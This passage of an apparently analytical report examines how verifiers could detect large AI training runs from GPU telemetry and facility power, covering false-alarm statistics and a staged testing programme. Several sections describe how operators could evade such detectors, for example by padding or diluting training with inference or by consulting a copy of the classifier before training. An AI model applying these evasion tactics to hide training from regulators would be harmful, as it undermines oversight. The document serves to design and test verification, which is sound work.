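Matching readings to tenants also takes good records. GPU readings from the Perlmutter supercomputer had no job identifiers, so Cankur and colleagues matched each reading to a job by machine and time. This worked because the scheduler gave every job whole machines. On a time-sliced GPU, two jobs would match the same reading.

Partitioning GPUs is a minor concern for detecting very large training runs. *Flex-MIG* (2025), which proposes a way to run one job across several partitions, excludes large language models and long pretraining runs because they already fill whole GPUs. Partitioning mainly makes it harder for providers to recognise small training jobs, such as fine-tuning or the pieces of a deliberately divided run.

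### Why prefill looks like training

Prefill resembles training in its arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte moved to or from memory. An H200 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations and move 4.8 trillion bytes per second, so it needs about 206 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. Below that, memory bandwidth limits its speed.

Consider a layer with *d* inputs and *d* outputs that processes *n* tokens together, at two bytes per value. It performs 2*nd*² operations. It reads *d*² weights and *nd* inputs and writes *nd* outputs, so

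arithmetic intensity = 2*nd*² ÷ 2(*d*² + 2*nd*) = *nd* ÷ (*d* + 2*n*)

With *d* = 4,096, processing one token gives an intensity of about 1, and processing 2,048 tokens gives 1,024. Training and prefill both process thousands of tokens at once, so their intensities fall in the same range.

Decode handles one new token per request. A batch of 200 requests would bring this layer's intensity to about 182, close to the boundary. But the GPU must also read a separate KV cache for each request. If all 200 requests have 4,000 tokens of context on the 8-billion-weight model, the GPU reads 16 gigabytes of weights and about 105 gigabytes of cache to produce the next 200 tokens. At that context length, the intensity of the whole pass is only about 30.

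Image models reach the training range in a similar way. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches, often about 200, and processes them together, so one picture is like a 200-token prompt. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at many positions in every picture, and reuses them more when batches are larger.

The breakdown of Rahman and Tajdari's 286 non-training configurations, 101 of which (35.3%) fell within the training range, fits this picture.

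| Work | Configurations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill with GPT-2 language models | 115 | Almost the same intensity as training |
| Convolutional image classifiers | 95 | Enter the training range as the batch grows |
| Decode with GPT-2 language models | 30 | Limited by memory |
| Vision transformers | 19 | Enter the range with a single image |
| Models with lower-precision numbers | 18 | Intensity shifts although the task stays the same |
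| Forward pass only, on an image classifier | 9 | The closest relative of training |

Rahman and Tajdari deliberately looked for difficult cases, so the 35% is not an estimate of how often real inference resembles training. They also compared everything with training in 32-bit arithmetic, while developers mostly train large models in formats with fewer bits. A different format would shift the range, but prefill would probably shift with it, since training and prefill do the same kind of calculation.

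Rahman and Tajdari conclude that a detector must look at how readings change over time. That conclusion follows for telemetry, but in a busy service those changes depend heavily on the customers.

### How far laboratory inference resembles real demand

On the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, the average request contained about 5,800 tokens and the average reply about 410. Since the model performs roughly the same arithmetic for each token in prefill and decode, prefill would account for about 93% of the arithmetic if the service recomputed every prompt. Decode still accounts for most of the customer's waiting time because it is much slower per token. By contrast, Gargiulo and Kulp recorded only prefill, and Wang and colleagues' default setup generated 512 tokens per request. Neither choice is wrong for a laboratory study, but a detector needs examples of long prompts with short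 answers if the GPUs will mostly be processing such requests.

However, the service uses prefix caching, which keeps the intermediate results of earlier prompts and reuses them when a new prompt begins the same way, as in a continuing conversation. Most requests on the platform reused cached results for either nearly all of their prompt or almost none of it, so two prompts of the same length can need very different amounts of computation. A verifier comparing a chip's work with the number of tokens it served would therefore also need a trustworthy count of cached tokens.

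Request arrival times differ even more from those in the laboratory. Wang and colleagues normally kept a constant 32 requests in progress. They also replayed 20-minute stretches of BurstGPT, a public record of requests to a Microsoft cloud service. One stretch had a fairly steady 5.1 requests per second, and another had 1.6 per second in sharp bursts. The pattern of arrivals changed the power signature more than any other factor. With sparse or bursty arrivals, the GPUs fell idle between requests. The usual range of their total power widened from about 20 watts to about 1,100 watts, and the steepest changes in power became about twenty times steeper.

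A detector fitted to steady inference might learn that inference draws nearly constant power. Real demand varies, so that rule would fail, though not necessarily by causing false alarms. When Rahman and Tajdari padded training with idle time, up to 95% of the total, a detector fitted only to ordinary work caught between 19% and 100% of the padded training, depending on the variant. The detector seems to have treated gaps as evidence against training. If so, it could correctly classify bursty inference but miss a training job that fills the gaps between requests. Adding training disguised in other ways to its examples raised average detection of padded training to 97.6%.

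Simulated demand can also be too smooth. *FineServe* (2026), a study of services with many models, found that requests cluster even within milliseconds, which the usual statistical description of the gaps between arrivals does not reproduce. Nixon and colleagues found that most models had uneven traffic and that busy and quiet periods tended to persist. Demand also followed daily and weekly cycles, so a reference recorded on a weekday afternoon may not describe a Sunday night.

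Over a year, the median reply length fell from a few hundred tokens to under 100, different models became the most popular, and the number of models in use each day grew from under 100 to a peak of more than 400. A signature check on such a platform would need new reference recordings whenever the popular models changed, and perhaps when customers started using the same models differently.

Some evidence from production clusters suggests that training and inference still differ in their power use when many servers are measured together. Vercellino and colleagues summarise a study by Patel and colleagues of language-model clusters in a commercial cloud. Training left only about 3% of the available power unused at its peaks, because the servers peaked together. Inference left about 21% unused, even though individual servers had high peaks. This supports looking at many machines together, but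 it is weak evidence about a single GPU, and the study was for power planning and didn't try to classify unknown jobs.

Public records of real demand usually contain requests but no power readings. Vercellino and colleagues list one from Microsoft with more than 44 million requests over nine days, and BurstGPT, with more than 10 million over 213 days. The best public substitute for the missing readings so far is to replay such records on instrumented machines, as Wang and colleagues did. Their replays used real arrival times and prompt lengths, but ran only one model at a time on a few GPUs. A natural next step would be to run Rahman and Tajdari's detector on these replays and on the fine-tuning recordings from the same collection. The detector would need refitting, because the fine-tuning recordings lack some of the nine readings it uses.

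### Reinforcement learning

Some work would be hard to label even for someone who could read all the software. The most important case is reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve reasoning and tool use. The model generates several answers to each task in a batch, and a checking program or another model scores them. The trainer then adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely and sends the new weights to the GPUs that generate the next answers.

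Generation usually takes most of the time in each step. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, measured 49% of each step on their basic workload and 58% on one with longer reasoning. They cite earlier measurements ranging from about 70% to over 90%. *Online Draft Co-Training for Speculative Decoding in Large-Scale, Long-Context RL Post-Training* (2026) reports 66–73% for mathematics and 56% for an office-assistant task, including the time spent running tools. These figures are for systems that alternate between generating and updating.

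Many newer systems do both at once on separate chips.

| System | Chips updating weights | Chips generating answers |
|---|---|---|
| *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a model that operates computers | 256 | 256 |
| *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) | 32 | 32 |
| *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) | 8 | 16 |
| AReaL, before the change described below | 6 | 2 |
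| AReaL-DTA, after it | 3 | 5 |

The last two rows come from *AREAL-DTA* (2026), which explains what determines the split. If all *N* chips could update at speed *U* or generate at speed *G*, a system with *u* chips updating and *g* generating runs at the speed of its slower half:

speed = the smaller of *U* × *u*/*N* and *G* × *g*/*N*

AReaL-DTA speeds up model updates by not repeating calculations on text that several answers share. With this change, the best split of the same eight GPUs went from two generating answers to five. A software improvement can therefore move GPUs from work that a detector would flag to work that it would pass, with no change in what the developer is doing.

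In the *Qwen-CUA* run, all 512 GPUs spent five days producing a new model, but half of them never updated a weight. A verifier who judged each GPU separately would correctly classify those 256 as not training. If the verifier then counted only the GPUs that updated weights, they would record about 30,720 of the job's 61,440 GPU-hours.

The gap is smaller when measured in operations, the unit legal thresholds use. Training on a token takes about three times as many operations as generating it. If the developer trains once on every generated token, generation accounts for about a quarter of the operations, however long it takes. Generating answers that are later discarded, or repeatedly processing long prompts, would raise that share.

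The correct label for a single GPU can also change over time. The baseline in the adaptive scheduling paper, for example, alternates between generating outputs and updating the model on the same 64 chips. According to *SortedRL* (2026), one round of generation for a 32-billion-weight reasoning model typically takes 15–20 minutes. If generation takes 15 minutes and makes up 85% of the step, the update takes less than three minutes. A detector that classified the job by the majority of its windows would label it inference, but one that raised an alarm after a few flagged windows in a row could catch the update.

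The GPUs that update the model may be harder to recognise than those in ordinary training. *Qwen-CUA* made 1,000 updates in about five days, or one every 7.2 minutes. Forward and backward passes continue between updates, but only about 1% of five-second windows would contain an optimizer update, so a rule that relies on detecting the update would miss nearly every window.

The GPUs that generate answers run the same software as an ordinary service, and decode limits them in the same way. But Gholipour and colleagues point out that when the trainer has to wait for all the answers, the answers start together, and GPUs that finish early stand idle until the slowest answer is done. Load would then rise to full and taper off in a slow cycle, which is rare with user demand. Systems that generate answers and update the model at the same time remove much of this pattern.

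The delivery of new weights may be a better clue. In *Qwen-CUA*, the generating GPUs could fall at most four updates behind, so they needed new weights at least every 29 minutes or so. At two bytes per weight, a copy of this 397-billion-weight model is 794 gigabytes, and an ordinary service has little reason to reload a whole model that often. Network records could show these transfers and link the GPUs generating data to the ones doing the training, although a one-minute sample like the one Jiang and colleagues used would usually miss them. Nobody has published a test of this method.

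The generation and updating halves of reinforcement learning can run on different kinds of chip. *AReaL-Hex* (2025) assigns them to different GPU models, because generation needs fast memory and updating needs fast arithmetic. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a separate cluster for scoring, which includes a language model acting as a judge. An agreement that allowed unrestricted inference at certain sites could therefore allow much of a reinforcement-learning run there, unless it also covered generation for training.

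### Fine-tuning on serving machines

Many companies adapt a model to their own data and then serve the result. More than half of the models on Nixon and colleagues' platform (5,252) were private models deployed by individual users, including fine-tuned versions. A provider that offers both fine-tuning and inference may run fine-tuning on its inference machines, especially in quiet hours.

This is training by any technical definition, but it leaves a weaker signal. Because LoRA leaves the original weights fixed, the backward pass skips one of its two large matrix products in each layer. Wang and colleagues calculate that this reduces a training step's computation from about three times that of a forward pass to about twice, leaving aside attention and the added weights. The optimizer update shrinks far more. For an 8-billion-weight model on an H200, updating every weight would take about 47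 milliseconds at the earlier estimate of 28 bytes per weight, while updating an added 1% would take about half a millisecond.

Rahman and Tajdari's diluted training, a disguise that mixes training with 2 to 20 times as much inference, is the closest published test of detecting honest fine-tuning on a busy server. A detector fitted only to ordinary work caught 52–60% of the diluted training, depending on the mixture. One fitted to other disguises, but not this one, caught 87% on average. A provider could do better by fitting the detector to jobs from its own fine-tuning service as well, since it knows when those jobs run.

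Even a correct alarm may not be useful to the provider. A law aimed at the largest models would not cover a customer fine-tuning a small one, so if a detector correctly flagged training many times a day, someone would still have to work out which jobs the law covers.

### Inference that helps to make a model

Bulk evaluation, synthetic data generation and distillation raise the opposite problem. In bulk evaluation, a developer runs a model on thousands of fixed questions, often at intervals during training. In synthetic data generation, one model generates text that another model later trains on. In distillation, a large "teacher" model supplies answers or probabilities that a smaller "student" model learns to match.

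| Work | Do weights change on this GPU? | Does the work help to make a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary serving | No | Usually not, unless the company trains on the replies |
| Reinforcement learning, generating | No | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning, updating | Yes | Yes |
| Customer fine-tuning | Yes, often only a few | Yes, usually a variant of an existing one |
| Bulk evaluation | No | Sometimes, if it guides a run in progress |
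| Synthetic data generation | No | Yes, possibly months later |
| Distillation, teacher | No | Yes |
| Distillation, student | Yes | Yes |

All three activities can keep GPUs steadily busy with similar requests, so their load is more like a regular cycle than a public chatbot's is. Large evaluation batches, among other loads, could produce a training-like rhythm at a facility meter. A teacher that supplies probabilities while the student trains is even harder to distinguish from training, because it processes whole texts in prefill-like passes and may run in sync with the student's steps. If teacher and student share a GPU, its readings will include activity from both.

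Inference can also make up most of the computation. With a teacher of 70 billion weights and a student of 8 billion, each token takes about 140 billion operations in the teacher and 48 billion in the student. About three-quarters of the computation is therefore inference, which changes no weights. The recitals of the EU AI Act count synthetic data generation towards a model's cumulative training computation, so a detector that correctly labelled the teacher's GPUs as running inference would leave out most of the computation that counts towards that total.

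Better hardware readings would not show whether a model is generating synthetic data for training or text for people to use. A model does the same calculation when it writes a million textbook exercises for students as when it writes them to train its successor, and the developer may not decide how to use them until later. A verifier who needs to know the purpose must track where the text is used. The alternative is to limit bulk generation for any purpose.

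## How many false alarms would a large deployment raise?

In laboratory tests, Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry detector wrongly flagged 3.06% of the windows that contained no training. A data centre with 100,000 GPUs produces 288 million 30-second windows a day. If none of its GPUs trained anything, the same error rate would give

100,000 × 2,880 × 0.0306 ≈ 8.8 million false flags a day

This estimate assumes that the windows don't overlap and that the laboratory rate also applies in deployment. Rahman and Tajdari started a new window every 15 seconds, which would double the number of flags, although neighbouring windows would share half their readings. The rate in deployment could be higher or lower, depending on the mix of workloads.

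### How many flags would be correct?

The share of flags that are correct, called precision, depends on how common training is. If a share *π* of windows contain training, the detection rate is *d* and the false-positive rate is *f*, then

precision = *πd* ÷ [*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*]

The table uses Rahman and Tajdari's detection rate of 98.9% and the same 100,000 GPUs.

| Share of windows with training | Correct flags a day | False flags a day | Precision |
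|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.28 million | 8.8 million | 3% |
| 1% | 2.8 million | 8.7 million | 25% |
| 10% | 28 million | 7.9 million | 78% |
| 50% | 142 million | 4.4 million | 97% |

Flags are therefore most reliable at sites where everyone expects training, while nearly all of them could be false at sites that have declared only inference, where a flag would matter most.

If 1% of windows contain training, raising the detection rate to 100% would increase precision by only 0.2 percentage points. Reaching 90% precision would require a false-positive rate of about 0.11%, nearly 30 times lower than the published figure.

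### Pooling windows and GPUs

A detector can reduce false alarms by judging several windows together, provided that its errors are independent. Suppose it raises an alarm only if it flags at least three of five separate windows. The chance of a false alarm is then

10*f*³(1 − *f*)² + 5*f*⁴(1 − *f*) + *f*⁵ ≈ 0.027%

The detector would raise about 16,000 false alarms a day across the 100,000 GPUs. If training took up 1% of the groups of five, precision would rise from 25% to 97%, and the detector would still catch nearly all ordinary training.

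A majority vote among GPUs is even more effective against independent errors. With a 3.06% error rate, the chance of wrongly flagging more than half of 64 GPUs at once is below 10⁻³¹. But if all 64 run the same workload and the detector mistakes that workload for training, it will flag all of them, and the vote won't prevent the false alarm.

Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. If the errors on any two GPUs have a correlation *ρ*, averaging over *N* GPUs reduces the random variation only as much as averaging over this many independent ones:

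effective number = *N* ÷ [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]

With a correlation of 0.1 between GPUs, 64 GPUs give about as much information as nine independent ones, and 1,024 give about as much as ten, so adding GPUs beyond 64 helps very little.

The published 3.06% false-positive rate could mean that each of the 100,000 GPUs produces about 88 scattered false flags a day, or that 3,060 GPUs are falsely flagged all day and the rest never are. Requiring three flags out of five checks before raising an alarm would remove almost all the false alarms in the first case but none in the second.

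Rahman and Tajdari's results for different window lengths suggest that many errors persist. Accuracy stayed between 98.2% and 99.0% for windows from 15 seconds to two minutes. If brief, random disturbances caused most of the errors, longer windows should have averaged them out and raised accuracy more.

Voting can also hide training. A majority vote over 64 GPUs would miss a fine-tuning job on 20 of them, and perhaps a reinforcement-learning job in which half the GPUs only generate answers. The verifier needs to group GPUs by job and, for mixed jobs, lower the number of votes required. That makes independent errors more likely to cause a false alarm.

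### What makes many GPUs fail together

The clearest example is a pool of GPUs that does only prefill, since one published classifier labelled all of Kimpson's prefill windows as training. If 5,000 of the 100,000 GPUs did only prefill, they alone would produce 14.4 million false flags a day. Observing the GPUs for longer or taking a vote within the pool would not remove these flags.

Bulk evaluation, or a service that receives requests at regular intervals, could also cause shared errors, and so can hardware. Kimpson and colleagues found a power-management cycle on an A100. Across many cards, these cycles should partly cancel out at a facility meter, but a detector that examined each card separately could misclassify every one.

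A fleet-wide driver update or a new power limit could also change the readings on thousands of machines overnight. The verifier would then see a rise in flags even though the workloads had not changed.

Some errors affect many GPUs at once but last only briefly. Kimpson's signature check flagged the first window of each decode run, so a provider that restarted a service on 1,000 GPUs might get 1,000 flags at once. A vote among the GPUs would not remove these flags, because the GPUs would all be flagged together, but waiting for several more windows would.

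When many flags share a cause, their number also overstates the work of investigating them. An inspector who confirms that one prefill pool is harmless can explain millions of flags. But if the verifier then ignores that pool, the operator could hide training there, so the verifier would still need to check it from time to time.

### Alarms that accumulate evidence

Kimpson's monitor also uses a three-of-five rule, and ends an alarm after five unflagged windows in a row. The rule is less strict than the calculation for separate windows suggests, because Kimpson's windows overlap. Each lasts five seconds and a new one begins every second, so five windows cover nine seconds and one brief disturbance can affect them all. Kimpson also tried rules from two of three to five of five. Each rule caught all 188 hidden training episodes, with at most two false alarms on decode and four on idle.

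A rule of this kind treats a window just above the threshold the same as one far above it, and forgets old windows quickly. In October 2026, Kimpson and colleagues described a test for facility power that keeps more of the evidence. It takes the score that their cadence tracker gives each five-minute window and compares it with the scores of 5,000 simulated windows from a facility without the large training run:

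*p* = (1 + number of reference scores at least as high) ÷ 5,001

This p-value is small when the window looks unusually like training. The test converts it into an e-value, a measure of evidence that can be multiplied from one window to the next:

*e* = 1 ÷ (2√*p*)

A window that scores in the top 1% of the reference (*p* = 0.01) has an e-value of about 5. A typical window (*p* = 0.5) has an e-value of about 0.7, which reduces the product. The test raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. This takes five consecutive windows at *p* = 0.01, or 25 minutes, but only two windows if both score above the whole reference.

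The limit of 1,000 corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Without training, p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes the average e-value 1. The product of the e-values then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. It can rise by luck, but the chance that it ever reaches 1,000 times its starting value is at most one in 1,000. This holds however long the verifier watches, so they can check the result and stop at any time.

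Kimpson and colleagues simulated 2,000 days without the large training run and got three false alarms, a rate of 0.15%. The 95% confidence interval, 0.05% to 0.44%, includes the intended rate of 0.1%. Under the disguise that was hardest for the test to detect, it caught 87% of runs within a day. A simpler rule that counts flagged windows gave two false alarms in 2,000 days, but it caught fewer runs and required the verifier to choose the observation time in advance.

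The simulated training lasted all day, which favours the test. During a quiet period, the product typically shrinks by about 18% per window, reaching around 10⁻²⁴ after a full day. If training began at that point and every window had a p-value of 0.01, the alarm would take more than three hours to go off instead of 25 minutes. Restarting the test daily would limit this delay, but each restart adds another 0.1% chance of a false alarm.

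The verifier would need a higher limit for a large fleet. If each of 100,000 GPUs had its own test, restarted daily with a limit of 1,000, there could be up to 100 false alarms a day on average. A limit of one million would reduce that maximum to one every ten days. Training with a p-value of 0.01 in every window would then need nine windows to reach the limit instead of five, which is a small delay if the windows are independent.

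### When the evidence repeats itself

Kimpson and colleagues warn that real false alarms could be more correlated than their simulated ones, for example because the same background load persists for weeks. The test would then count the same peculiarity as new evidence in every five-minute window. The formula gives an e-value above 1 for any p-value below 0.25, so a harmless load that always scored in the top quarter of the reference would eventually set off the alarm. If it always scored at *p* = 0.05, the alarm would sound after nine windows, or 45 minutes.

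Sharing a reference also makes the p-values correlated, because chance differences between the reference and normal behaviour affect every comparison in the same direction. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) examines this effect on Fisher's method, another way of combining p-values. With three times as many new observations as reference observations, a test designed for 5% false alarms had an actual rate of 20.5%. The rate approaches 50% as the number of new observations grows.

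This effect should be small in Kimpson and colleagues' simulation, which compares 288 windows a day with 5,000 reference windows. At that ratio, Bates and colleagues' formula gives Fisher's method a false-alarm rate of about 5.5% instead of 5%. If 100 facilities shared the reference for a day, a combined test of all of them would have a false-alarm rate of about 26%. The e-value test uses a stricter limit and should tolerate small differences better. Enlarging the reference cannot correct for recording it under the wrong conditions.

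### What half an hour without an alarm proves

Kimpson's signature check raised no alarm during 0.475 hours of declared decode. If alarms occur independently at a constant rate *r*, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is *e*^(−*rT*), where *e* is here the mathematical constant 2.718. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the recording leaves plausible:

*r* = 3.0 ÷ *T* = 3.0 ÷ 0.475 ≈ 6.3 alarms an hour

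At that upper bound, 100,000 GPUs would raise 630,000 false alarms an hour. The true rate could be close to zero, but the recording is too short to tell. Kimpson notes that overlapping windows make alarms correlated, so the bound is approximate. The classifier in the same study raised three alarms, which gives an estimate of 6.3 an hour and an upper bound of 16.3. The signature check did better, but the sample is too small to show how much better it would do in use.

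A fair account of a detector gives both the number of alarms and the share of time spent in alarm, because the number alone can mislead. With the faulty decode-only reference, Kimpson's check raised only four alarms in more than eight hours of idle time, but together they lasted almost the whole time.

### How many false alarms can each user accept?

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what happens after an alarm. The table gives illustrative limits for 100,000 GPUs. The last column shows how long the whole fleet would have to run without a false alarm to establish each limit with 95% confidence, again assuming independent alarms.

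| User | Response to an alarm | Example limit on false alarms | Alarm-free time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Staff review a job | 50 a day | 1.4 hours |
| National regulator | Formal request for records | 1 a week | 3 weeks |
| Party to a treaty | Inspection in another country | 1 a year | 3 years |

A provider can tolerate the most false alarms, because it can review jobs instead of windows and already knows who its customers are. If 100,000 GPUs were divided into 64-GPU jobs that each lasted a day, there would be about 1,560 jobs a day. Misclassifying 3.06% of them would raise about 48 false alarms a day, which a small team might be able to review. But if 1% of the jobs were training, precision would still be about 25%, because grouping windows into jobs doesn't remove errors that affect whole jobs.

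The provider could instead limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flagged cases that are innocent. Bates and colleagues prove that a standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, controls this rate on average even when all the p-values use the same reference. The method ranks *N* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank *k* for which the *k*-th p-value is at most *kq*/*N*, where *q* is the highest rate the provider will accept. It then flags the first *k* cases. Rare training is hard to pick out by this method too, because flagging a single GPU out of 100,000 with *q* set to 10% requires a p-value no higher than one in a million, and therefore a reference of about a million windows.

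Rahman and Tajdari suggest that a regulator looking for secret training would accept more false positives to catch every run, while a provider would use a stricter threshold to avoid flagging legitimate customers. But the stricter threshold would probably suit both, unless the training is brief or well disguised. A month of training produces about 86,000 windows on each GPU, so missing half of them would matter little if the detector reliably flagged the rest.

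Seferis and Fist propose that providers report only sufficiently large workloads to a regulator, using customer identifiers instead of legal names. This would keep many false alarms about small workloads from reaching the regulator and reduce the harm to a customer whose job was misclassified. It would not help a company whose large inference service looked like training every day.

Under a treaty, even a few false alarms could damage trust, and three years without an alarm is too long to wait before using a detector. Kimpson compares such monitoring to nuclear safeguards, which offer one way to handle false alarms. A broken seal may be an accident, so inspectors check by verifying the nuclear material itself, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *IAEA Safeguards Glossary* (2022). Where the material is difficult to verify, they normally use two containment or surveillance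 measures together.

A verifier of AI training could likewise require a chip-level detector and a facility meter to agree before sending inspectors. If their false-positive rates were 3.06% and 1% and their errors were independent, both would raise a false alarm about 0.03% of the time. But a prefill pool with a regular rhythm might trigger false alarms in both. There is also no agreed equivalent of measuring the nuclear material. Inspectors might examine protected logs or repeat the declared work, if the treaty gave them access.

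## What testing would justify relying on such a detector?

A detector can classify thousands of windows correctly and still fail at another data centre. Windows from one run share a program, a machine and a day, so the detector tends to get them right or wrong together. Rahman and Tajdari measured 98.2% accuracy on 26,496 windows, which they tested in five groups. The windows came from 1,396 runs, or about 19 per run. If the windows were independent, accuracy would typically vary by about 0.18 percentage points between groups, but the reported variation is 0.84 points. If that figure is the standard deviation between groups, the variance is about 21 times what independent windows would give, so a run provides roughly as much information as one independent window.

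Runs on one cluster share its network, drivers and cooling, so testing a thousand more of them would reveal little about how the detector performs on another cluster. The relevant sample size is therefore the number of independent sites, chip types or operators tested, depending on what the verifier wants to claim.

### How many sites are enough?

Suppose that the detector would fail at a share *p* of all sites, and that a verifier tests *n* sites chosen at random. The chance that it passes at every one is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the results leave plausible, at 95% confidence:

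*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Sites or chip types tested without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Rahman and Tajdari's detector worked on all nine GPU models when they left each one out in turn. At 95% confidence, it could still fail on up to 28% of similar models. Showing with the same confidence that it fails at fewer than 5% of clusters would take tests at 59 clusters with no failures, or 93 with one.

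Even the 28% is optimistic, because the formula assumes that the tested units are independent, random draws from the population that the claim covers. Chip types don't meet this assumption, because researchers test the models they can buy or rent, and detection tends to succeed or fail on related models together. The nine GPUs come from one maker and only four generations. If each generation behaved as a single unit, the bound would be 53%. A sample of today's chips also can't include next year's. A verifier would do better to list the chip types in use, test each one, and treat every new type as untested.

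Random sampling is more realistic for clusters, since a regulator could draw them from a register. But a low failure rate may not be enough if the operator can choose where to hide training. Suppose a country has 20 large sites and the detector fails at one of them. A government that knew this would put its secret training there, and a treaty verifier would have to test 19 of the 20 sites to have a 95% chance of finding the failure. A cloud provider that mainly wants to know what its customers are doing could accept that failure rate.

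### Mistakes that other fields have made

Researchers who detect attacks on computer networks have faced a similar problem. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Sommer and Paxson asked why network operators rarely used the machine-learning detectors that did well in research papers. Their reasons included the serious consequences of errors, the great variety of normal traffic and the lack of realistic test data. They recommended testing on real traffic from large networks, ideally several.

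Kimpson, citing their work, says that anomalies are hard to detect when permitted behaviour is open-ended. This difficulty is one reason to make operators declare every workload.

In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common errors and found at least three in every paper. In 90% of the papers, the data did not fully represent the real problem, and 73% used information that a detector would not have in practice. More than half relied at least partly on laboratory tests without dealing with their limits. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still advises researchers to read about these errors before designing an experiment.

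In one of their examples, a well-known detector caught 96% of malicious Android apps when the harmless apps came from Google Play and the malicious ones from Chinese app stores. It caught 85% when both kinds came from Google Play, although its overall accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. Google Play's web address was among the five strongest signs of a harmless app, so the detector had partly learned where apps came from. A detector of AI training could make the same mistake if most of its recordings of training came from one cluster and most of its recordings of inference from another. Recording both on every cluster would reduce the risk.

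Electrical engineers face a closely related problem when they use models to predict how data centres will respond to grid faults. Cheerla and Yogarathnam reviewed 160 documents and found no case in which anyone had fixed a model of a particular data centre in advance and then successfully tested it on a separate measured disturbance. In two comparisons with real events, a standard model did not match the measurements. Refitting it to each event reduced the error, but nobody tried the refitted model on a new event.

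Cheerla and Yogarathnam propose separating calibration, which adjusts a model to known data, from validation, which tests the unchanged model against a criterion set beforehand. Testers of a training detector should follow the same rule and fix its features, weights and alarm threshold before each test.

### A test programme in five stages

No published standard says how well a training detector must perform, so the pass criteria below are only examples.

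| Stage | What to measure | Example of a pass criterion | Claim that a pass would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Simultaneous measurement | A known multi-node training run and comparable inference, on the chips and at rack and facility meters | The power swing at each meter is within 25% of the prediction from chip readings, and clearly exceeds that of inference | Training on this cluster leaves a measurable signal at these points |
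| 2. Held-out tests | Detection and false-positive rates with one maker, cluster, software stack or serving load left out, then with several left out together | At least 95% detection and at most 1% false positives in the worst case | The detector carries over to the kinds of change tested |
| 3. Blind trials | The detector's answers on jobs that a third party chooses and schedules | No misses in 59 training jobs and no false alarms in 299 other jobs | At 95% confidence, it misses under 5% of such training jobs and wrongly flags under 1% of such other jobs |
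| 4. Long recordings | Alarms, time in alarm and changes in scores over at least eight weeks of normal operation | False alarms stay within the user's limit, and the detector catches known training every week | The detector remains reliable at this site over a similar period |
| 5. Retesting | The same set of jobs before and after each driver, firmware or model change | Every category still meets the limits from stage 2 | The earlier results still apply after the change |

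The first step is to measure a training run on the chips and outside them at the same time, because an outside meter can't detect a signal that never reaches it. Kimpson and colleagues call their statements about what reaches such a meter predictions until this is done. They plan a study of real multi-GPU training, but the equipment is not yet available. Cheerla and Yogarathnam similarly point out that measurements at one point, such as a server rack, do not establish what happens at another, such as the facility's grid connection.

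Testers could run the same training job on 8, 16, 32 and 64 nodes. If the nodes change power in step, the swing in total power should be eight times as large on 64 nodes as on eight, compared with only about 2.8 times if they fluctuate independently. The inference workload used for comparison should draw the same average power as the training job, so that the detector can't distinguish them by average power alone. Repeating the run with power smoothing switched on would show how much of the signal remains.

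In the second stage, it makes sense to leave out one thing at a time first, so that any failure has a clear cause. Suppose the testers have recordings from four chip makers, eight clusters, three software stacks and four serving loads. Leaving out each of these in turn takes 19 tests, and leaving out every combination of one cluster and one serving load takes another 32. These joint tests matter because a detector might handle a new cluster and a new serving load separately but fail when both are new. Leaving out a maker is already a joint test, because it also removes all the clusters built with that maker's chips.

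The testers should judge the detector on its worst result, because an average of 98% over four chip makers could mean 100% on three and 92% on the fourth. Even if the detector had no failures on eight clusters, the upper bound on its failure rate at new clusters would still be 31%.

For the blind trials, an independent laboratory would choose the jobs and keep the schedule secret. The detector's developers would submit their answers before seeing the correct ones. Everyone would have to agree beforehand how to label ambiguous work, such as that of GPUs that only generate answers for reinforcement learning. The limits in the table apply to jobs like those the laboratory chose. If all the jobs ran on one cluster, 59 successes would still be a sample of only one cluster.

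A trial with ordinary jobs supports claims only about honest operators. Arp and colleagues recommend also testing against attackers who know the detector and adapt to it. Rahman and Tajdari did this in their last round of tests. In one attack, the evader ran a copy of the classifier and trained only while the copy put the probability of training below 30%. Such tactics escaped detection up to 94% of the time. After they added other attacks of this kind to the examples the classifier learned from, it caught 43–87% of the attacks it had not seen. A blind trial for a treaty should include attackers with at least this much knowledge.

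Long recordings would cover weekends, changes in demand and some ordinary faults, which short laboratory runs mostly miss. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that a verifier could set the alarm threshold using the facility's own recordings from periods without training. The verifier could use the first two weeks for this and the remaining six for the test.

The detector needs retesting because small changes can invalidate earlier results. In Kimpson's experiment, an update that lowered scores by just 0.03 would have made the detector miss some cases of the hardest disguise. Cheerla and Yogarathnam describe data-centre owners who changed their protection settings after grid disturbances, so that models built earlier no longer matched the installed equipment. A new driver might require only repeating the fixed set of jobs, but for a new chip generation, testing should restart from the first stage.

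### Checking that the detector still responds

Once a detector is in use, the absence of alarms could mean that nobody is training or that the detector has stopped working. To tell which, the verifier runs a positive control, which is a known training job, and checks that the detector flags it.

The control has to resemble the cases the detector needs to catch. When Kimpson corrupted the signature check's threshold, the check still caught plain training but missed training hidden beside inference, so a control that used only plain training would not have revealed the fault. A provider worried about small fine-tuning jobs on busy servers should use such a job as the control. For a facility meter, a suitable control would be the smallest prohibited run, with the shortest pauses an operator could realistically achieve.

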